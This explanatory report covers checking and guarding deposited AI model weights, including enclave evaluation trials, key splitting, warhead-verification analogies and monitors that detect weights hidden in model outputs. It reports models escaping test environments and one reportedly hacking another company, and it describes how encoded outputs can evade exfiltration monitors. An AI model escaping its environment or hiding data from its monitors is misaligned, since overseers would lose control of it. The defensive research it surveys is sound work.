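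The institute and Anthropic each set up a server holding its own material and a mock copy of it. A researcher wrote the test code using the mock copies, and both organisations reviewed and approved it. The original files then went over encrypted channels to an enclave in Microsoft's cloud, which combined an AMD processor with Nvidia's H100 chip. GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, stood in for Anthropic's private models, and five rows from CAMEL-bio, a public collection of biology questions and answers, stood in for the institute's secret tests.

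The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the test and delivering the results took 71 seconds, and people spent the other 27 minutes or so preparing the test and agreeing to it. A larger model would take longer to run, and a better chip would speed up only the computing. If a company updated its secret model every two weeks, as in the earlier escrow example, the two sides would need a standing agreement on the code to avoid negotiating every time.

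Neither side had a secret at stake in the trial. The enclave hid the weights and the five rows, but the institute could see the model's architecture. Anthropic could read the institute's test code, according to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025). Beers and Toner, who work at a Georgetown University centre that was an early supporter of OpenMined's software, conclude that scaling up is now a matter of engineering because the basic research problems are solved. The trial's own report is more cautious. It warns that when a model runs on many chips, the timing of messages between them could reveal proprietary information, and it calls for research on this.

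### An audit on ordinary processors

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a more complete record of what an enclave has tested. The enclave takes fingerprints of the weights, the test code and the test data, and the chip signs these together with the result. The signed statement goes into a public log. Later, another enclave can attest that the model answering a user has the fingerprint in the log, the comparison Scher and Thiergart suggested.

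This is the most useful idea in the three trials for a deposit scheme. If a developer registered a checkpoint's fingerprint in March, the verifier could compare it with the fingerprint in the June test report and know that the enclave had tested the declared file, without holding that file. The same design also handles rounding, which changes a model's fingerprint. The developer loads the full model into an enclave, which rounds the weights and signs a statement linking the old and new fingerprints.

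Schnabl and colleagues tried the design on the eight-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta. They used Amazon's Nitro enclaves, which run on ordinary processors and have limited memory, so they rounded the weights to four bits each. The model answered 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks, covering general knowledge, summarising and toxic language.

| Measure | In the enclave, 4-bit weights | Same 4-bit weights, no enclave | AI chip, 16-bit weights, no enclave |
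|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Knowledge questions answered correctly | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic outputs | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The enclave itself barely changed the results. Most of the lost accuracy probably came from rounding and from limiting the model to shorter inputs. A verifier trying to measure a model's capabilities would not want to lose seven points that way.

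By Schnabl and colleagues' own prices, running the model in the enclave cost about 48 times as much as running it on an AI chip. They report 21.7 times, but by the same prices that is the ratio for the ordinary processor without an enclave. In the enclave, a 1,000-token answer would take nine minutes, and 500 such answers would take about three days. Enclaves on AI chips should be far cheaper. Nvidia's engineers put the slowdown for the H100 below 5%. Both OpenMined reports repeat that figure, but neither trial measured it.

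### The double-blind test of Gemini

In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a trial in which both sides had real secrets. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, compare it to an exam whose questions the student can't see in advance. Trask and colleagues give the technical details.

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights Google keeps private. The model ran in Google's own cloud, on a machine with one H100 chip and an Intel processor. AVERI used reserved prompts that no model had ever processed, taken from AILuminate, a benchmark by the industry consortium MLCommons. They covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. AVERI's staff held the keys to the prompts and the answers, and graded the answers themselves.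 Singapore's AI Safety Institute then ran a separate test, using its own private prompts to try to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore.

According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither tester could see the weights, and Google DeepMind could see neither the prompts nor the answers. The paper gives no scores and doesn't say how many prompts the testers used. It shows that lawyers and security staff at several organisations would accept such a test, but outsiders can't use it to judge the model. The testers could usefully have sent some non-secret questions to both the enclave and the public version of Gemini, and reported whether the answers agreed.

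Trask and colleagues also list ways the trial fell short of its design. They had hoped to run Gemini using only open-source components, but this would have taken too much engineering, so nobody outside Google could inspect all the code. Outsiders couldn't rebuild the enclave's operating system to check its measurement, because building it requires private signing keys. Google's own service signed and verified the attestation.

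Google therefore owned the model, ran the cloud, supplied code that AVERI couldn't read and confirmed that the enclave was sound. AVERI knew about the hidden code and accepted the arrangement. That seems reasonable when the worst outcome is that test prompts leak to a company that would suffer badly if anyone found out. An inspectorate checking whether a company had broken the law would need a better arrangement.

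Lugani and Narjala (2026) write in *Verifiable, private AI*, a Google Cloud announcement from June, that customers can have Intel, instead of Google, verify the attestation. Later tests could use this option, although Intel also makes the processor.

### What the trials left untested

| Trial | Model | Test material | Hardware | Real secrets at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trask and colleagues, 2024 | GPT-2 | 5 rows of public biology questions | AMD processor and Nvidia H100 | None |
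| Schnabl and colleagues, 2025 | Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks | Ordinary processors in Amazon's cloud | None |
| Trask and colleagues, 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Private prompts, number unpublished | Intel processor and one Nvidia H100 | Weights and prompts |

All of these models had already been released. Epoch AI's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (Jun 2025)* dates a preview of the Gemini model to June 2025, more than a year before the trial was announced. Anyone could already question it over the internet, so the enclave's main benefit was hiding the questions from Google. With an unreleased model, an enclave would give outsiders access they otherwise lack, and the company might also need to keep the answers secret. AVERI's staff received the model's full answers, but a company with a secret model might agree to release only a score, as in the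 design by Schnabl and colleagues. The grading would then also have to happen inside the enclave.

The models were also small enough to avoid the hardest engineering problem, which is protecting a model spread across many chips. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights of the two-terabyte model from earlier sections would fill 25 of them. Every link between those chips would need encryption, and an observer could still learn something from the timing and size of the messages. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers in May, judges that current enclaves typically don't suit the largest models, which have several terabytes of weights. Trask and colleagues say their next step is clusters of many machines.

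In all three trials, the testers only asked questions and read answers. In *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argue that some evaluations also need the model's word probabilities, its internal state or a version without safeguards. An enclave could in principle run a tester's program on the model's internals and release only a summary, but none of the trials tried this.

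For a deposit scheme, the most serious omission in the trials is that they didn't show whether the developer had loaded its best model. If a company loads the weaker of two models, the enclave will report that model's fingerprint, run the tests properly and sign an accurate result. Bucknall and colleagues cite Volkswagen, which fitted cars with software that recognised the official emissions test and changed how the engine ran. They point out that an AI developer wouldn't need anything so sophisticated, because it usually knows when a test is taking place and controls which version the tester gets.

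Developers already choose between versions of a model to suit a test. Trask and colleagues cite a study that found one leading developer had tried 27 private variants of its models on a public leaderboard, then published the best scorer. A developer facing inspection would be tempted to submit the least alarming version. Beers and Toner expected future versions of OpenMined's system to include safeguards against swapping an audited model for an unaudited one. The log designed by Schnabl and colleagues would let a user check that a particular answer came from the tested weights, but only if the developer runs its models in enclaves and publishes the attestations.

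Developers may have their own reasons to do that. *AViD Workshop 2026* describes proving which model version is running as feasible with current methods and commercially useful, because it would also reveal tampering by a company's own staff. Anthropic has committed to building a prototype that signs a model's outputs so that others can attribute them to a specific set of weights. Signing every answer would still not reveal a second model that the company never connected to the signing system. Finding that model would require the checks on chips and traffic described earlier.

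### Whether both sides can trust the chip maker

Testing in an enclave requires the developer and the verifier to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of each other. The manufacturer could certify a fake chip that reports whatever measurement its owner chooses. It also writes the chip's lowest-level code, which is secret. Neither side could easily detect cheating by the manufacturer.

Trask and colleagues reply that the chip maker and the cloud provider would have to cheat together. The chip maker could issue a false certificate, but the machine holding the data is in the provider's building, and the provider can't forge the chip maker's signature. A user who thinks the two companies have little reason to conspire can therefore be confident that nobody is reading the data and that the right program is running.

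This reply assumes that the chip maker, the cloud provider and the two parties to the test are all separate. In the trial by Schnabl and colleagues, Amazon both made the enclave technology and rented out the machines, so it would not have needed a second company's help. In the Gemini trial, Google was both the cloud provider and one of the two parties. Because Google also signed and verified the attestation, it could in principle have vouched for a false one without help from Intel or Nvidia. There is no sign that it did, but AVERI relied on Google's honesty more than the reply suggests.

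Researchers with physical access to the machines have also broken commercial enclaves. Intel and AMD have generally responded that their products aren't designed to withstand such attacks and that customers should rely on the security of the building. That is reasonable for a bank renting space from a reputable cloud company, but it doesn't help a verifier whose adversary owns the building and, with enough skill, might break the enclave without the chip maker's help. Schnabl and colleagues include attackers with physical access in their threat model and rely on memory encryption to stop them, which is more protection than the chip makers promise.

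The reply is still fairly strong for a test between two companies, or between a company and a friendly government. Google and Intel would risk much of their business by stealing a list of questions. Lugani and Narjala report that Apple now runs part of its private AI service for users on Google's machines, with enclaves from Intel and Nvidia among the protections. The announcement is marketing, but Apple competes with Google and a leak would embarrass it, so its decision is some evidence that the arrangement works between commercial rivals.

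### Enclaves between rival states

If Chinese inspectors tested an American model in an American data centre, the chip maker (Intel, AMD or Nvidia) and the company running the building would both be American. The inspectors would have to believe that the US government couldn't persuade or compel the two companies to cooperate in secret, over a model that it might regard as vital to national security. Because both companies answer to the same government, they don't provide the independence that the reply needs. If they did cooperate, the developer could read the inspectors' questions, and a false attestation could hide the substitution of a weaker model.

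Suppose American inspectors test a Chinese model in a Chinese data centre. If the chips are American, the developer may fear that they contain a hidden way to leak the weights. The inspectors have to worry that Chinese engineers, who have unlimited time and access to the machines, have extracted a chip's private key and can sign any attestation they like. If the chips are Chinese, the certificates come from a Chinese company, which the inspectors have little more reason to trust than the developer itself.

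*AViD Workshop 2026* also concludes that methods relying mainly on attestations from inside an adversary's data centre are likely to be insufficient on their own if the adversary has the resources of a state. It suggests adding enclosures that prevent or at least record tampering, and outside measurements, such as power use, that the chips' own software can't falsify as easily. Some participants want open-source hardware that both sides could inspect, but such hardware is still far from being able to run a frontier model.

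Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on enclaves from several manufacturers. If an American and a Chinese chip both gave the same result for the same weights, faking it would require both manufacturers to cheat or an attacker to compromise both machines. But each machine would hold the weights and the questions, so a flaw in either one could expose them.

Rival states could reduce that cost by placing both machines in a guarded room that lets out only the agreed result, as in the auditing environments that Cankaya designed to work without trusted chips. The walls and guards would be the main protection for the secrets, and the attestations would be a second check on which software and weights the machines had loaded. A thief who defeated the encryption would still have to get two terabytes of data out of the building.

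## The risk that a deposited model is stolen

The speed of a thief's connection mostly determines how quickly they could get a model out of a building. A model with 1.05 trillion weights stored at one byte each takes up 1.05 terabytes, or 8.4 × 10^12 bits. Over a link that carries 10 gigabits a second, a thief could copy it in 840 seconds, or 14 minutes. At 1 megabit a second, the copy would take 8.4 million seconds, or about 97 days. If guards noticed the slower copy after two days, the thief would have only 2% of the file, which is almost worthless alone, but guards would not notice the 14-minute copy in time.

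At two bytes a weight, as in the earlier examples, both times double. A thief willing to lose some accuracy could round the weights to four bits, which would halve the original times. A thief with physical access to the machines doesn't need a network connection, since a solid-state drive the size of a stick of gum can hold the whole model.

### What each form of deposit adds

The developer keeps its own copy whatever form the deposit takes, so a deposit doesn't make the original any safer. The added risk of theft depends on how many extra copies the deposit creates and who can get near them.

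| Form of deposit | Extra copies of the weights | Who gains a chance to take them |
|---|---|---|
| Hash commitment only | None | Nobody |
| Encrypted weights in escrow | One locked copy, and a readable one whenever someone opens it | Anyone who gets both the file and enough of the key; people present at the opening |
| Inspection where the weights already are | A temporary copy in the auditing environment | Inspectors, and whoever built or tampered with their equipment |
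| Readable copy handed over | One permanent copy, plus any backups | The verifier's staff and contractors, its host government, and anyone who hacks them |

Suppose thieves have a 2% chance each year of stealing the model from its developer. If the developer gives a readable copy to a verifier with equally good security, the chance that at least one of them loses it is 1 − 0.98 × 0.98, or about 4%. If the verifier's own risk is 10%, the combined risk is nearly 12%. These numbers are invented, but they show why a developer would care more about the verifier's security than about the number of copies.

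An extra copy also increases the risk of theft more for an unreleased model than for a released one. A company that sells access to a model may run it on thousands of machines in several countries, so one more copy adds little risk. A model that serves a single research team may exist in only one cluster.

### How well developers guard weights now

The usual yardstick comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report for the RAND Corporation by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues. It defines five security levels by the attackers that a developer could probably stop. According to a summary of the same name by the security firm Irregular, whose chief executive is a co-author of the report, the report identifies 38 distinct ways to attack and estimates which kinds of attacker could carry out each one.

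| Security level | Attackers it can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and dishonest insiders |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state agencies |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable state agencies |

Companies don't publish their security level. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a conference talk, estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, that a few might be starting on SL4, and that some were much further behind. She co-leads a task force of about 40 people that wants American developers to have the option of SL5 by about 2028, and she said they weren't on track. This is one well-placed person's judgement from May 2025, and the companies may have improved since then. But Nevo's call for a national effort, in *A Sprint Toward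 Security Level 5*, would also make little sense if American companies had already reached SL5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first attempt to specify what SL5 requires, describes attackers with expertise years ahead of anything public.

For a deposit between rival states, SL5 is the relevant level, because the verifier's own government is one of the attackers it describes.

The British government is at an early stage too. In January 2026 it asked companies and researchers how to protect AI data centres. Its request, *Secure AI infrastructure* (2026), lists theft of model weights first among the possible results of an attack. The technology ministry, the AI Security Institute and the National Cyber Security Centre run the research programme. One of its eight possible research areas, the most useful for deposits, covers ways to stop unauthorised copying of weights and to verify that a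 system runs exactly the approved ones. That would address both theft and the third authenticity question (whether the deposited model is the one in use). The government asked respondents whether their ideas were concepts, prototypes or ready to deploy, so it evidently didn't know how much of this existed.

### Thefts and break-ins

Publicly confirmed thefts of model weights seem to be rare, though victims have good reasons to keep quiet and may not know about a theft. The clearest case is Fireworks AI, an American company that runs open models for more than 10,000 customers. Cybernews' *Uber confirms data breach exposing thousands of drivers’ personal information* (2026) reports that in October 2026 attackers used an employee's credentials to enter Fireworks' network and reached some customers' model weights and datasets. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time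 in several weeks* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report, mentions partly built models. Investigators blamed a financially motivated criminal group for that breach. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reported that intruders got in again later that month through an outside cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' development machines.

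The Fireworks case is relevant to escrow because a company that keeps models for many owners is in much the same position as a custodian. Fireworks isn't a frontier developer, though, and many of the stolen models were probably adapted from models that anyone can download. The attackers used one employee's credentials the first time and a supplier's weakness the second, and other companies, including Uber, lost data as a result.

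Outsiders have used a restricted Anthropic model without, as far as anyone has reported, copying it. Anthropic had limited Claude Mythos Preview to about 40 organisations in April 2026, but a small group in a private chat was using it on the day of the announcement, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (2026). One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group guessed the model's location from information that hackers had taken from Mercor, a training-data company. Jungco's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* reports that Anthropic found no evidence that the access went beyond the contractor's system. David Lindner, a security officer at another firm, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that giving 40 organisations access probably meant giving it to thousands of people. A verifier that lets its staff question a deposited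 model would also increase the number of people with access, even if the weights never moved.

A rival can benefit from a model's answers alone by training another model on them, a method called distillation. In September 2026 American agencies accused six Chinese firms of doing this on a large scale with Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). An unreleased model is safe from distillation until someone outside can ask it questions. A test with a few thousand questions would give a rival state very little to train on, but a standing right to query the model could give it much more.

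The model itself may also be a threat. In 2026, some misconfigured outside test environments let models under test reach real systems. Models also escaped from a developer's own environment. OpenAI said that its systems had broken out of a testing environment and hacked another AI company (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue*). Thiergart wants developers to treat capable models as a new kind of insider that might help to copy the weights. A verifier that runs a deposited model would have to do the same, with less experience of that model than its developer has.

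### Splitting the key

An escrowed file is only as safe as its key. The secret-sharing method mentioned earlier, which lets any three of five parties unlock the file, hides the key in a curve.

Suppose the key is the number 42. The machine that encrypts the file picks two random numbers, say 17 and 8, and forms

f(x) = 42 + 17x + 8x²

All the arithmetic wraps around at 101, as a clock's does at 12, so 108 becomes 7. The five parties receive f(1) to f(5), which are 67, 7, 64, 36 and 24. The machine then erases the key and the two random numbers. Three points determine a curve of this kind, so any three parties can find where it starts, at f(0). For the first three the rule is

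key = 3 × f(1) − 3 × f(2) + f(3) = 201 − 21 + 64 = 244

Subtracting 101 twice leaves 42. If only the first two parties conspire, they learn that the key is 79 plus the third share. That share could be anything from 0 to 100, and so could the key, so two shares reveal nothing about the key. The method is the same for a real key, which has up to 77 or 78 digits.

The five parties holding shares might be the developer, its government, a rival government, the verifier and a neutral custodian, with any three shares enough to open the deposit. If a thief has a 5% chance of stealing any one share in a year, and the thefts are independent, the chance of getting at least three is about 0.12%. If each party has the same independent chance of losing its share, the chance that too few remain to open the deposit is also about 0.12%. Requiring all five shares would protect better against theft, but a single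 loss or refusal would then block the opening. If each party had a 5% chance of losing or withholding its share, this would happen about 23% of the time.

The weak assumption is that the five parties are independent. If they all keep their shares on the same brand of device, one flaw exposes every share, and the developer and its government may act as one party with two shares. A state agency could also copy the encrypted file now and collect shares over several years. The parties can defend against this by periodically replacing the shares, without changing the key, so that old and new shares can't be combined.

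Splitting the key also stops protecting the model once the parties open the file. Some methods unlock a file without assembling the key in one place, but the weights still end up readable on some machine, which needs the same protection as the developer's own.

### Limits on outgoing data

A cap on outgoing traffic can slow the theft of a model without delaying inspectors nearly as much, because the model is far larger than anything they need to send out. Ten thousand answers of 1,000 tokens each come to about 40 megabytes of text, roughly 1/26,000 the size of the example model. If the room could send out only 10 kilobits a second, the answers would take nine hours to send and the weights would take 27 years.

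A commercial data centre can't be nearly so strict, because it sends its customers hundreds of gigabytes a day. The cap also has to apply to the building as a whole. If 10,000 machines each have their own limit of 1 megabit a second, together they can send 10 gigabits a second, and a thief who controls them all could again copy the model out in 14 minutes. A cap doesn't stop somebody from carrying out a drive in their pocket, so inspectors and guards would still have to search people at the door.

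### Weights hidden in ordinary answers

A thief who controls the machine that writes the answers could hide the model's weights in the answers. For example, "big" could stand for 0 and "large" for 1 wherever either word would fit. The text would read normally, and a partner posing as a customer would collect the bits.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* proposes to detect this with a replay like the one described earlier. An isolated server repeats a random sample of the developer's logged answers, and the test sorts their tokens into three classes. A token is safe if the recorded seed makes it likely, suspicious if the seed makes it unlikely but the model ranked it among its top few choices, and dangerous if it fails on both counts. To bound the leak, the researchers counted how many tokens would pass the test at each position. A thief can send one bit where two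 tokens would pass, and nothing where only one would.

They tested models with 3 to 30 billion weights. On the largest, a version of Qwen3, replay cut the information a thief could get out to under 0.5% of what the text could otherwise carry. With enough traffic to otherwise carry out a one-terabyte model in about a day, the theft would take more than 200 days. The false-alarm rate is less clear, since the abstract gives it as below 1% and the introduction as 0.01%.

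The guarantee holds only if the replay server and the logs are trustworthy, the thief can't predict which answers the server will check, and there is no other route out of the building. A developer can arrange most of this for its own staff. If the verifier and the developer suspect each other, they would need something like Cankaya's duplicate clusters to decide whose replay to believe.

A follow-up, *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, found a more practical problem. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) tried the three-class test on four models and raised an alarm at the first dangerous token. When the thief didn't know the random seed, the test missed every attack and raised an alarm on every stream of honest traffic. The thief used only words that the model already ranked highly, which count as suspicious at most, while rounding differences on honest machines occasionally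 produced a dangerous token. The original paper had left open how to combine the evidence from many tokens, so the follow-up chose its own alarm rule. A more tolerant rule would have done better on honest traffic but would still have missed the thief. Warr, who works at Anthropic, is a co-author of both papers.

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues instead add up evidence over whole answers. Suppose that at most 10% of honest answers contain a changed word that rounding can't easily explain. The monitor starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it by 5.5 after an answer with such a word and by 0.5 after an answer without one. For honest traffic the average multiplier is at most 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1, so the score doesn't grow on average, and its chance of *ever* reaching 200 is at most 1 in 200. If tampering raised the share of such answers to half, the score would pass 200 after about eleven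 answers. Their system averages seven scores, each with a different definition of "hard to explain", and keeps the total chance of a false alarm below 1% however long it runs.

In the tests, the new monitor caught every thief who didn't know the seed, typically within 6 to 14 answers, and raised no false alarms. A thief who knows the seed is harder to catch if they change words only where two candidates are nearly tied, like "harbour" and "port" in the earlier example. On one 30-billion-weight model, such a thief went undetected for 250 answers while leaking 0.03 bits per token. That model uses only some of its weights for each token, but the researchers warn that four models are too few to show that this design is the cause.

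At 0.03 bits per token, stealing the example model's weights would take about 280 trillion tokens, or nine months of output from a service that writes a trillion tokens a day. A thief could get a 256-bit decryption key out in about 8,400 tokens, which is eight or nine long answers. Replay therefore protects the weights well but the key poorly, so key shares should never be on a machine that also writes answers.

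### When a few bits are enough

The filtered answers that leave an auditing environment contain far less data than a model's ordinary output. If a dishonest verifier could choose the checks freely and got one yes-or-no answer from each of 3,000 checks a day, stealing the weights at one bit per answer would take nearly eight million years.

But ten such answers are enough to find out how many layers the model has, if the number is below 1,024. Five hundred characters of code contain at most 4,000 bits, so the verifier could obtain them in under two days. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that people can learn some of the techniques behind a model from a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. Thiergart thinks these secrets are harder to protect than the weights, since a few lines of code may be all a rival needs. An inspector could memorize them, and no cap or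 filter would prevent that.

Agreeing on the checks beforehand, as in Cankaya's design, works well for questions such as whether a model is on the approved list, but less well for searching for unknown dangers. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) describes a kind of access that lets a tester run any process on the model without copying the weights. Such a tester could design a process whose output reveals whatever it wanted to know.

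A developer could limit the damage by capping the number of bits each inspection can output. A score between 0 and 100 with two decimal places carries about 13 bits, so 100 scores would carry about 1,300, a third of the code in the example. Rounding the scores to whole numbers would halve that. Both sides would have to decide how useful the extra digits are to the inspectors.

### Whether an international body could guard the weights

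The best argument for an international body is that its job is simpler than a laboratory's. A laboratory's researchers need the weights every day, and Thiergart said in 2025 that some still kept them on laptops. She expects SL5 to require far simpler systems, possibly with no outside connection, and she isn't sure that a company could keep serving customers at that level. A vault for encrypted files has no customers or product deadlines, and could stay offline between openings. Laboratories also rely on ordinary office software. thezvi reports in *AI #192* that hired or friendly hackers got into Anthropic's internal chat system, Slack, through weaknesses in other companies' products.

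A vault holding every developer's best model would be one of the most attractive targets for theft in the world, and its staff would come from the countries most interested in stealing from it. Cankaya suggests inspection teams of mixed backgrounds who watch each other. This makes secret theft harder but doesn't protect the vault from the state that hosts it. He also warns that a state could practise on a replica before attacking the real system.

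Official bodies also have a mixed record. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reported that in November 2026 hackers breached an open-source intelligence system used by the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, and that the FBI was investigating a break-in at its national crime database. The intelligence breach reportedly didn't reach classified systems. This is modest evidence that isolating a network helps protect it, and that a wealthy government struggles to protect the networks it doesn't isolate.

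An international body could probably guard a locked, offline file at least as well as a laboratory guards the weights it uses every day. Running readable models would be much harder, since the body would need the laboratory's computers and engineers and would inherit most of the laboratory's weaknesses. Even a very good vault would add to the developer's existing risk of theft.

Tlaie and Farrell doubt that an international regulator is realistic soon and suggest that national authorities accredit the testers. National and international control could be combined by keeping the locked file in the developer's country and giving an international body some of the key shares, which it can keep on paper in a safe. A thief who stole those shares would have nothing usable. If the developer's country held fewer than three shares, it couldn't open the file without foreign consent. It could still refuse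 to hand over the file, so the international body would need inspectors with a right to check that the file was still there.

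## Lessons from warhead inspection and software escrow

Arms inspectors have faced a similar problem since the 1980s. Treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, counted missiles, submarines and bombers, which are hard to hide, and treated them as a measure of the warheads they carried. A treaty that required countries to dismantle the warheads themselves would need inspectors to confirm that each object entering the dismantling plant was a real warhead, because a country could otherwise take apart a dummy and hide the weapon. But the inspectors must not learn what the warhead contains or how its parts fit together. Many people argue that revealing this would breach the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to Fichtlscherer, Kemp and Brandt (2026), in *Reconstructions of Single Pixel X-Ray Transforms with Applications in Nuclear-Disarmament Verification*.

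Nearly all the evidence comes from experiments and exercises. No state has yet tried to verify the dismantling of another's warheads under an agreement, as Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026.

### A sealed box that answers yes or no

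An information barrier is a device that measures a warhead's radiation, analyses the reading and shows the inspector only a pass or a fail. *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) traces the idea to CIVET (Controlled Intrusiveness Verification Technology), which the US Brookhaven National Laboratory began developing in the late 1980s. *Building a dedicated information barrier system for warhead and sensitive item verification* (1999) reports that American agencies had used CIVET on warheads and their components in exercises.

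CIVET checks for agreed properties, called attributes. A related device, described by Seager (2007) in *Trusted Radiation Attribute Demonstration System (TRADS) and Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS)*, checks, for example, that an object contains more than a declared mass of plutonium and that the plutonium is weapons grade. Seager warns that the declared mass may have to be well below the real one. If a warhead held 4 kilograms and the declared mass were 2, the host country could remove nearly half the plutonium and still pass. As Glaser, Barak and Goldston observe in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (2012), once the thresholds are fixed, the host knows exactly which kinds of cheating will succeed.

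A verifier who tests a model on some hard tasks before sealing it in escrow would have the same difficulty, because a company that knew the pass mark could deposit the weakest checkpoint that reached it.

TRIS, which Sandia National Laboratories built around 2000, instead compares the warhead's radiation with a recording from a genuine one, called a template. The detector sends its readings to a welded steel box that contains two small computers. The "red" computer analyses the secret reading, while the "black" one runs the keypad and display and receives only selected messages from the red one. The box has no permanent memory for secret data, so switching it off erases the reading.

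The inspector can check the box in two ways. An electromagnetic scan of the case takes about ten minutes and reveals drilled holes that have been plugged or welded. The inspector can also type in a key, which the box combines with its own software to produce a fingerprint, and compare the result with that of an identical box known to be sound. If the inspector picks a new key each time, the host can't prepare the right fingerprint beforehand. In principle, though, a rigged box could keep a clean copy of the software and use it to compute the fingerprint. A developer could cheat in the same way, by fingerprinting the declared model while running another.

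### Where the reference warhead comes from

A template is useful only if it came from a real warhead. If the host supplied a dummy as the reference, every matching dummy would pass. Arms-control researchers call the trusted reference a "golden copy" and usually propose that inspectors choose it at random from the warheads on deployed missiles. The inspectors can't look inside it, so they rely on the country being unlikely to put dummies on the missiles it depends on to deter an attack.

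The equivalent for AI would be to take the reference from a model in use rather than from a file the company chose. An inspector could pick a pod without notice, have the fingerprint of its weights computed there, and compare it with the fingerprint of the deposited checkpoint. A company that ran a decoy on its researchers' pods would slow down its own research. This argument is weaker for models than for missiles, because changing a missile's warhead takes a crew and special equipment, while a company can swap a model within minutes. The inspector's choice would therefore have to take effect before the company could react. Random selection would also miss any pod the inspector didn't know about.

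Templates also have to allow for innocent differences. Plutonium changes as it ages, so TRIS gives little weight to the part of the radiation that comes from americium-241, which builds up over time. Host and inspector have to agree on how much variation to accept, and a cheat can exploit that tolerance, as with the tolerance for rounding differences in AI chips. The template is secret, so someone has to store it securely for as long as the treaty lasts. TRIS signs each template with a key made from two random numbers, one from each side, so that neither side can later substitute another template.

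### Comparing two secrets without measuring either

Glaser and colleagues wanted a test in which the equipment never records a secret. They explain the idea with marbles. Alice has two bags with 60 marbles each and wants to prove to Bob that the numbers are equal without telling him the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets and puts the same random number of marbles in both buckets of a pair. Bob picks nine pairs to inspect and finds that the numbers match in each pair. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the last pair. If those buckets already held 412 marbles each, Bob counts 472 in both. He learns that the bags held equal numbers of marbles but not how many, because he doesn't know the starting number.

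Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, built a system that compares objects using neutrons. They fired neutrons through an object at seven detectors, tubes of a gel-like material in which neutrons produce visible bubbles. With nothing in the way, each detector would collect about 1,200 bubbles. If a thick part of the genuine object lets through only enough neutrons for 500 bubbles, the host secretly loads that detector with 700 beforehand. With every detector loaded this way, a genuine object brings each total to about 1,200, so the readings don't reveal its design. A fake that let through enough neutrons for 650 bubbles at the same detector would bring its total to 1,350, far outside the normal scatter of about 35.

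The host could try to load the detectors to suit a fake. To guard against this, the inspector decides at random which set of detectors goes with the reference warhead and which with the others. Suppose the host presents nine fakes alongside one genuine reference, with nine sets of detectors loaded for fakes and one for the reference. All the detectors match their warheads only if the genuine set happens to go to the reference, which has a one in ten chance. If it doesn't, the mismatch might still go unnoticed, say 10% of the time. The host's chance of escaping is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 19%. A second independent round would cut it to under 4%.

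A host who cheats also risks revealing the secret, because a mismatched detector shows part of the difference between the objects. Philippe and colleagues regard this risk as a deterrent. A fingerprint check on a model carries no such risk, because a mismatch reveals nothing about the hidden file.

The 2014 journal version, *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, suggests that similar methods could compare other confidential data. Comparing AI models is already easy, however, because a hash commitment shows whether two files are identical without revealing either. The more useful lesson is that the host has to fix its preparations before the inspector makes a random choice. Cankaya's system follows that order, since the network taps send out their fingerprints before the verifier picks any to check.

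### Why trusted electronics remain unsolved

The host has to be sure an information barrier doesn't leak the warhead's design, and the inspector has to be sure the host hasn't rigged it to give a passing result. Whoever handles the device last can alter it. Once it has measured a warhead, the host has good reason not to let it leave the site, but the inspector may need to take it apart to trust the result. Kütt and Glaser write that after thirty years of research, no system has met both parties' demands at the same time.

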